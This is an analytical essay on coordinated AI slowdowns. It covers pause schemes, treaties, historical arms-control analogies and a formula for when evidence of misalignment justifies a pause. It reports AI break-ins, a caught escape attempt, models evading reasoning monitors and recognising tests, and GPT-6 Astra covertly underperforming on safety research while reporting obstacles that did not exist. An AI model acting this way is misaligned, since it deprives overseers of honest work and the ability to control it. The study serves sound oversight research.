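Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who enforces it:

| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|
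| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

They find the mutual auditor especially promising because it applies the same tests to everyone and companies might accept it. If each developer hired its own auditor, the auditors would have trouble agreeing on what counts as dangerous, and a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

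Something like a voluntary slowdown happened in July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own records and halt some of its tests. Google, however, did not disclose its May break-ins until September, and a pause can't spread to other companies if the one with the dangerous model doesn't tell them about the problem.

The scheme also suits a dangerously capable system better than a distrusted one. Alaga and Schuett say that alignment tests could trigger a pause in principle, but Agent-4 had not clearly failed a test, and its overseers disagreed about what the signs it had shown meant. Under a joint scheme, OpenBrain's rivals would have had to stop work because of evidence that half of OpenBrain's committee didn't accept.

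### Agreements between states

An agreement among American companies would not stop a Chinese company, so Plan A in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a deal between governments. Companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly and with their work visible to each other. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. He thinks governments will probably not listen, but that it is still good to recommend what would help.

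The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty for the international halt it prefers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

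The coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factories and send inspectors to the datacentres. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half its capacity, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster would be of little use for training a frontier model unless better methods greatly reduced the computation required, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into such methods.

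They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They admit that the treaty they propose would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

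The treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so a company would not have to withdraw a distrusted system it had already trained. But the treaty would ban designing a successor, the research that made Agent-4 most dangerous. The overseers would still have to decide what to do with the system, but they would do so without a rival close behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who prefer deterrence to a halt, call their arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project by covertly spoiling its training runs or, at the extreme, physically attacking its datacentres. Each state has reason to make this threat because a rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control of a very powerful one and dominate the other states. Hendrycks and colleagues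 think states are already close to this situation, though keeping it stable would require clear warnings about which actions provoke which responses, datacentres far from cities and some ability to monitor each other's projects.

The main attraction of deterrence is that rivals don't have to trust each other. But it requires good intelligence, and a distrusted system used internally is hard to detect from abroad. A government that learned of one might also strike too late, after the system had copied itself, or hit a project that was about to shut the system down. Only states can make this threat. OpenAI can't lawfully sabotage Anthropic, so deterrence doesn't slow the race between American companies.

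### What companies and governments agreed to in 2026

In late July, soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

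The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one estimate, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that people would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed about its safety in the same way.

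The letter shows that many people who build these systems would welcome a way to slow down together. It's weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit, since it doesn't include one.

In September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

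1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, not halting progress.

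Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. By December, that first step was furthest along. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them.

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord could help an overseer learn about a distrusted system, but it doesn't oblige a company to slow down when a competitor does.

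On 30 November Amodei called for a law, because one company that ignored a voluntary scheme could endanger everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would let regulators block a model's training, release or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). By then both companies wanted rules for the whole industry, but they had not agreed on a limit.

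Governments have mostly agreed to talk. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their texts match closely, but the two governments have not agreed on a name for what they are discussing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American name, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it a dialogue on "AI".

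Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting on 19 November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and on the same day as the meeting Trump told other leaders that he opposed global rules that could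 constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

Neither country has promised to slow anything down. The incident channel is the most useful part for an overseer with a distrusted system, because a government could use it to show the rival what the system had done. In AI 2027, OpenBrain had no such channel.

### Deciding what to slow

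Companies can't keep to a slower pace until they agree on what to measure. Scher and colleagues count the computing operations used in training because inspectors can check the count against chips and electricity use. But training methods improve, so models trained at the same limit will be more capable each year.

Amodei would rather limit capability. A government agency would set capability thresholds, and a company whose model crossed one could not continue training or deploying it until safety had improved to match. Capability is closer to what people are worried about, but he has not proposed any thresholds. A model that hides its abilities could also stay below a threshold, which is a serious problem if the reason for slowing down is that overseers distrust the model.

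In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed this as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a base model has been through pretraining only. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same figure. The figures would be fairly easy to compare if everyone used the same text. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a company could hold its perplexity steady and still make its models much better at hacking or research. OpenAI's own pause in August was in reinforcement learning, so it would not have shown up in this measure.

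None of these measures covers internal use very well. A company can use a model it has already trained to work on its successor without starting a large training run, and inspectors who count chips would see only that the chips were busy. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build its successor would address this, but someone would have to be inside the company to check it, so his other steps depend on the embedded evaluators.

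### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because this harms their customers. A joint delay of new models could look like such an agreement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, expected antitrust problems, and Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They point out that other industries have received antitrust exemptions for matters of public importance, but they are not antitrust lawyers and leave open whether these agreements would be lawful. Even a lawful contract might not hold, because a company could break it and pay the penalty, and almost any penalty would be small to a company that expected to win the race.

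A law requiring everyone to slow down would largely solve this problem at home, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. It would still not cover developers abroad.

### Developers outside the agreement

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the usual assumption that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake a slower United States. It puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, a difference of about seven months. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from.

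ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could restrict computing power or automated research and lose only part of its lead. If American companies instead held finished models back from customers for another six months, the lead might not shrink at all. This is encouraging for a regulator, but a company could still have a distrusted model design its successor during the delay.

Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that slowing down at home would gain enough time. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate hard. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing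 and try to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If solving it takes a year or two, the United States could perhaps get that time from its own lead and from China's dependence on it, but if it takes a decade, only an agreement with China would provide enough time.

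### "Why stop when we are winning?"

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders put this question to the President when China offered a treaty. He had no answer, but there are at least two.

A leader can get better terms while it is ahead. China offered concessions because it was behind, and it would have had no reason to offer them after catching up. A leader that distrusts its own system also doesn't know that it is winning.

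The rival's position may be the harder problem. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead, and he wants to keep American export controls on chips. A rival could reasonably call this an offer to stay behind permanently. The United States tightened its chip restrictions, and China threatened countermeasures, even though Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety at the Shenzhen meeting days after the restrictions were tightened. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would have to give up its lead under their treaty, which makes it easier for China to sign but harder for an American president.

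Negotiations take time, and OpenBrain had two months. A joint slowdown can help an overseer in that position only if the governments have already worked out most of it. The July letter's signatories were asking for this preparation.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 without a treaty. Each government announced that it would not test as long as the others didn't, and they began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva.

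The pause lasted almost three years, though under growing strain. President Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The three powers had to decide for themselves what counted as a test. American scientists at Los Alamos carried out a few dozen experiments that produced a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and the government did not count them as tests.

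On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. In a televised address on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy said that the Soviets had prepared for many months and then carried out more than forty tests in about two months. One of them, on 30 October, was the largest man-made explosion ever, at around 50 megatons.

The United States was much less ready. It carried out a small underground test on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had. Kennedy's explanation, in the same address, was that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place, or keep its laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. He said his government had looked into doing so and found it impossible.

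The United States therefore lost several months of readiness by holding back, but it kept its lead. Kennedy told the public that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, though he thought further Soviet tests might if the United States did not test. In return, the three powers put no new fallout into the air for 34 months. The talks that had begun with the moratorium continued, and in August 1963 the same three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

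The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of their lasting nuclear test ban because they could not agree on how to verify compliance. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The ban did cover explosions in the atmosphere, which each side could easily detect from abroad without inspectors.

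The American monitors could detect a Soviet test after it happened but had not given their government enough warning of the preparations. An AI pause would have the same weakness, because a company could keep its data, code and staff ready and restart whenever it chose. But its rivals might recover faster than the United States did in 1961. OpenAI restarted its training within two weeks in September 2026, and a company that moves its engineers to safety work can move them back. The Senate insisted on precautions before it approved the 1963 treaty, and the government promised to keep its laboratories strong and to stay ready for atmospheric tests. Before a pause, companies could agree on what each may keep ready.

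### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and limited further research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is close to what people now say about misaligned AI. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries.

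The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug manufacturer but secretly worked on weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people at military and civilian institutes, working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

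In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

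Soviet officials did not believe in American restraint either. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the United States was cheating too, until he toured its former weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing. The United States had really given up its program, but had never shown this in a way the Soviets believed. A company that withdraws an internal model without letting anyone check would have the same problem.

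The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because its generals had never found much use for them and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Giving them up gave the Soviet Union a secret advantage for about two decades, which the Soviet Union never used in a war. The United States no longer risked an accident like Sverdlovsk at its own weapons plants, and the convention is one reason no government openly admits to having biological weapons.

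A country that cheated on an AI agreement could gain far more than one that cheated on a bioweapons ban. Stockpiled anthrax does nothing until someone uses it, while a hidden AI project could use each model to build a better one, so even two years of cheating might decide the race. But the cheating would also be harder to hide. Soviet bioweapons plants passed for drug factories because the two use much of the same equipment, whereas a datacentre large enough to train a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors would be more likely to find such a datacentre than to learn what a company was doing with a model it had already trained.

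## How much evidence of misalignment is enough

People who would keep using a distrusted system and people who would withdraw it disagree about how sure an overseer must be before stopping. Agent-4's defenders wanted something close to proof that it was misaligned. Jacob Coxon, when he left Anthropic, demanded extraordinary confidence from anyone who carried on. An overseer who finds both standards too extreme has to weigh the strength of the evidence against the disadvantages of stopping.

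### Four kinds of evidence

A sign of misalignment is strong evidence if misaligned systems show it much more often than loyal ones do. By that standard, odd test results are the weakest evidence. Internal signals of deception are somewhat stronger, repeated unauthorised acts are stronger again, and an attempt to undermine oversight is the strongest. The order is rough, because a very clear test result could outweigh a vague internal signal.

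Odd test results are weak evidence of misalignment because almost every model produces some. When Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it saw concerning behaviour in simulated settings from all of them but judged none to be egregiously misaligned. The wording of a test may also cause such results. In some Google DeepMind tests, according to eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents*, models schemed or sabotaged work only when the prompt encouraged agency, awareness of their situation or hidden goals. A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that sabotage became less common when phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" were removed from the prompt. A model that needs such a cue may be acting out a role it knows from fiction. That is only partly reassuring, since the prompt for a real job could contain the same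 words.

Internal signals of deception come from probes or from a model's written reasoning, and they are harder for the model to fake than an answer. But probes raise false alarms, and a company running many copies will see a lot of them. OpenBrain had 300,000 copies of Agent-4, so a probe that wrongly flagged one honest copy in a thousand would have flagged about 300 even if every copy was honest. A model may also be thinking about deception because its task involves it. Overseers can check for this by comparing the flags with those from an older, trusted model doing the same work.

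Repeated unauthorised acts show what a system does when it has real access. The usual innocent explanation is that the system misunderstood or tried too hard. Google DeepMind (2026) found that most of the events its monitors flagged had these causes rather than adversarial intent. According to eWeek, that finding drew on one million internal coding tasks. Google offered a similar explanation for Gemini's break-ins in May. The company did not count them as misalignment, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, because Gemini believed the systems were part of the test and did nothing further after gaining access. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the safety organisation Nightingale Collective, replied that Google had ruled out a more serious danger too quickly.

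Misbehavior that comes from trying too hard can still be evidence of misalignment. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving a problem, or at least about convincing people that they have solved it. A model that has learned to put a high score above its developer's permission is pursuing an aim nobody intended, so it is misaligned even if it has no hostile plan. The overseer may fear such a model less, but still can't trust it with work it could fake. Repeated misbehavior is unlikely to be a freak accident, but ten acts with the same cause aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

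An attempt to undermine oversight is the hardest evidence to explain away, because a loyal system has few reasons to disable a monitor or alter a log. Still, the monitor may be blocking the assigned task, an outsider may have hidden instructions in the material, or the model may again be playing a role. Knowing whether the system concealed its actions helps in judging these explanations. In tests involving a fictional alignment project, Anthropic distinguishes covert sabotage, where a model secretly changes the work, from unauthorised interventions that the model discloses. Disclosure suggests that the model disagrees with its instructions or is too persistent, while concealment suggests that it expects its overseers to object and intends to proceed anyway.

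When OpenBrain voted on Agent-4, it had an odd test result (adding noise improved the model's work) and internal signals from the probes. It had not caught the model attempting anything harmful. But the two pieces of evidence came from different methods, so one faulty instrument could not explain both, and together they were considerably stronger than either alone.

### An illustrative threshold

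A simple formula can turn this into a decision. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 1 and let

- *p* be the chance of catastrophe if use continues,
- *s* the chance of catastrophe after a pause that keeps the lead,
- *q* the chance that the pause loses the lead,
- *r* the chance that the rival's system then causes a catastrophe, and
- *d* the harm of losing to a safe rival, as a share of the harm of a catastrophe.

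Continuing has an expected loss of *p*. If the developer pauses, it keeps the lead with probability 1 − *q*, and its expected loss is then *s*. With probability *q* it loses the lead. The rival's system may then cause a catastrophe, with probability *r*, and if it doesn't, the developer has lost to a safe rival and suffers *d*. Pausing is therefore better when

*p* > (1 − *q*)*s* + *q*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*]

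Suppose *q* = 0.3, *s* = 0.05, *r* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.19, so the developer should pause if it thinks continuing has more than a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

Overseers don't observe *p* directly. To connect it to the evidence, suppose that a misaligned system left in use causes a catastrophe half the time and a loyal one never does. A *p* of 19% then corresponds to a 38% chance that the system is misaligned. If the overseers began by thinking that chance was 10%, they would need a sign that is about 5.6 times as common among misaligned systems as among loyal ones. The table gives the same figures for other cases, with one number changed at a time:

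| Case | Pause if *p* is above | Chance of misalignment needed | How many times as common the sign must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 0.19 | 38% | 5.6 |
| Losing is as bad as catastrophe (*d* = 1) | 0.34 | 67% | 18 |
| Losing to a safe rival does no harm (*d* = 0) | 0.16 | 31% | 4 |
| Pause is unlikely to lose the lead (*q* = 0.05) | 0.07 | 15% | 1.6 |

An odd result that most models produce would not reach even 1.6. A concealed attempt to disable a monitor could well exceed 18, which would be enough to justify a pause even to an official who considers defeat as bad as catastrophe.

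Lowering *d* from 0.2 to 0 makes little difference, because most of the first threshold comes from the danger of the rival's system. An American company that might lose its place to another American company therefore can't dismiss the worry about rivals just because *d* is small. To dismiss it, the company needs a reason to think the other company's system is safer than *r* = 0.4 implies.

Some people would put *p* above every threshold in the table before seeing any evidence about a particular system. One is Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the field should probably slow down now. His estimate covers a whole course of development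 rather than one model, so an overseer can't use it directly as *p*, but it suggests that a starting estimate of 10% may be too low.

### Short pauses and long leads

The formula multiplies every term involving the rival by *q*. If a developer is six months ahead and stops for two weeks, *q* is close to zero and the threshold falls towards *s*, which is 5% in the example. Overseers can therefore justify a short pause on evidence that would be far too weak for an open-ended withdrawal, and use the pause to look for stronger evidence.

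The threshold could be lower still. A fixed *s* means that a pause leaves the same danger however bad the system is. If a pause instead removes three quarters of the danger, whatever its size, the first threshold hardly changes, but the one for *q* = 0.05 falls from about 7% to 3.4%.

This only works while the lead is long, and each pause shortens it. Six two-week pauses take nearly three months off a lead, so *q* is higher for the sixth than for the first. A developer that pauses at every odd test result would have no lead left when a serious one appeared.

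The formula leaves out the value of what overseers learn during a pause, which may be the main reason to pause, and the customers and research lost when the alarm is false. It also treats the rival as fixed, although the rival might slow down or speed up on seeing the evidence. It allows only two choices, but an overseer could keep the system writing routine code and take it off work on its successor, which would lower *p* without a full stop.

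A subtler mistake is to count only the leader's own system in *p*. If a careless rival keeps working a month behind, its system could cause a catastrophe whether or not the leader pauses. An overseer who counts this danger in *r* but not in *p* will underestimate the risk of continuing.

Even the lowest threshold in the table is more than 20,000 times the three-in-a-million limit that Compton set for the first atomic test. The formula shows which of two choices is less dangerous, but both may be far more dangerous than anyone should accept. People who find that intolerable have a strong reason to want the rival to slow down too, because a slowdown by the rival would reduce *q*.

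### A caught escape attempt

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, doubted in 2024 that even the strongest kind of evidence would settle whether to keep using an AI. His essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* imagines a company whose AI does almost all of its research. Without provocation, a copy of the AI starts trying to hack the datacentre and continues for hours until staff shut it down.

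Some staff conclude that every copy of the model is plotting against them and want to stop using it. Their colleagues reply that the model does strange things all the time and was probably imitating something. They add that competitors are three months behind with models that are just as dangerous, and that those competitors won't stop. Shlegeris found this reply hard to answer.

Under the formula, the colleagues would be right if the rival's system is exactly as dangerous as the leader's (*r* equals *p*) and the pause is certain to lose the lead (*q* is 1). Pausing is then never the better choice, because the danger is the same and the developer also loses its lead. But if *q* is 0.3 and the other numbers are as before, pausing is better whenever *p* is above 12.5%. So the colleagues' argument holds against an open-ended withdrawal when a rival is three months behind, but not against a two-week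 pause.

Some of Redwood Research's other work is less pessimistic than Shlegeris was. *Catching AIs red-handed* treats giving up a model that has tried to escape as the simplest and most obvious response, and considers it plausible that developers will adopt this as a policy. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, also from Redwood, considers what to do if a developer knowingly keeps a scheming model in use. In that case, the developer might at least put a much larger share of its resources into containing the model.

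In 2026 developers responded better than Shlegeris had feared, though under easier conditions. OpenAI paused access to its long-horizon model after the model disguised its actions, and it paused training after another model escaped on 20 September. But neither model was doing almost all of the company's research, and OpenAI could expect to resume fairly soon, so its *q* was small.

Google gave a version of the colleagues' reply in real life when it explained that Gemini had thought it was in a test. Developers have also kept releasing models that are harder to check. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI added monitoring and released it anyway. Neither finding shows that the model wants to evade anyone, so releasing it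 isn't the same as ignoring an escape. But releasing a model that is harder to check makes the next escape attempt harder to catch, and a policy of stopping after an attempt is caught is less useful if fewer are caught.

### Evidence the suspect helped to produce

An estimate of *p* is only as reliable as the tests it is based on, and a distrusted system may have written the tests, run them or summarised the results. Suppose the overseers put the chance of misalignment at 40% and use an audit that passes 95% of loyal systems and 20% of misaligned ones. A pass lowers the chance to about 12%. If the system has influenced the audit, and a misaligned one would therefore pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 39%, though the result would look the same to the overseers.

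Evidence that the system produces against itself deserves more weight than evidence in its favor, because a misaligned system has little reason to incriminate itself falsely. Overseers can use a distrusted system to look for faults, as long as they don't take its failure to find any as reassurance. German investigators made this mistake with their own searches during the Second World War, when they repeatedly cleared the Enigma cipher machine.

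GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to notice that a model's help is poor. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI's researchers saw the model add unnecessary steps to safety work, abandon solutions that were working, and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

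OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol had not behaved this way.

This looks a lot like Agent-4's poor work on alignment, but OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy. His simpler explanation was that the model might find these tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. This is believable because safety research often involves asking a model to deceive or break rules. The practical damage is similar either way, because an investigation that relies on Astra would get less out of it than other projects do, and the investigators might not know. Astra had also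 done perfectly in the two tests OpenAI modelled on its earlier trouble, but neither was designed to find this fault.

OpenAI's comparison works well for a distrusted system because it measures finished work and doesn't depend on the model's account of its own reasoning, but it only works on tasks that people can grade.

Recognising a test can also change how a system behaves, and not always for the better. The comment on Google's scheming tests mentions a model that concluded it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. Test awareness can therefore produce false alarms as well as false reassurance, so overseers can't correct for it by assuming that a system is always worse than its score.

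### The dispute over Gemini 4

The argument over Google's newest model is about whether Google has shown that the risk is low. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 safety report, finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole and concludes that people remain involved, though AI is automating some of the work. If so, Argon has much less opportunity than Agent-4 to pass on its aims.

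thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying it cannot rule out that the model, without added safeguards, is approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness at which it could undermine or evade human oversight.

Google used to have a simpler argument, which didn't require knowing whether a model wanted to scheme. Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, proposed testing whether a model could work out its circumstances and reason its way around oversight. A model that failed these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope, and warned that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a case that a developer writes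 about its own model.

If Google can't rule out that Argon is able to scheme, it has to show that the model isn't inclined to or that Google's safeguards would catch it. Both are harder to show when a model can detect tests, and thezvi reports that Argon does so much more often than earlier Gemini models. He quotes its reasoning about a hack it might attempt: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A test that records only actions would count holding back as good behaviour, but the model's stated reason was that people would find out.

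The evidence on monitoring is more encouraging. Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat the monitors when it has a motive, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The monitors would therefore be more likely to catch a hidden plan that required difficult work.

thezvi's main complaint is about the reasoning from the results. He often could not tell what a score meant, and he found that Google compared Argon now with one older model and now with another, so that Argon always came out ahead. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the same general complaint about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that they usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. Yet thezvi doesn't think Argon is dangerous enough to raise the big alarms. He and Google are closer on how dangerous the model is than on whether the report proves it.

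METR took a similar position on one of Anthropic's reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion of "very low" risk on the evidence Anthropic gave, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. The absence of such reports is fair evidence about a capability many customers would notice, but it would be poor evidence about hidden aims.

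Outside review would help with Gemini 4 too, depending on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a later Anthropic report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But reviewers who see only the developer's report can test little beyond its logic.

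Agents told never to give up reportedly tried to break into the website of the research group Epoch AI in October. This adds a little to the case against Argon, although Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch AI had not verified that the agents ran on Gemini 4.

None of this evidence puts Argon's risk anywhere near the 19% in the example. But it is much harder to show that the risk is below the 3% or 7% at which a short pause would be worthwhile. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set no figure or other explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk the company would accept. Without such criteria, Google and its critics could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk was low.

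## How large a lead is and how competition changes risk-taking

An overseer who uses the threshold formula has to estimate how likely they are to lose the lead if they pause, and how bad that loss would be. When a rival is close behind, the overseer may be tempted to set both estimates high.

### How close the leading developers are

First place in AI changes hands often. The research group Epoch AI counted 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Most leaders lost first place without pausing anything. If the chance of losing it is the same every week, a leader has about an 18% chance of losing it within two weeks and a 45% chance within six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay.

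The threshold formula assumes that a developer that continues will keep its lead. But a company whose lead usually lasts seven weeks could lose it even without pausing. It should count only how much a pause raises the chance of losing the lead, which may be much less than the total chance.

The gap between countries is longer. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. ChinaTalk estimates a gap of six to seven months.

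Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are also close behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they lagged the best closed models by about three months on average, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to eight months that December. Both figures are about a year old, but they matter to a developer considering withdrawing its model. If it went back to a model eight months old, its customers might be able to download an equally good one for free.

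### Why a benchmark gap is not a strategic lead

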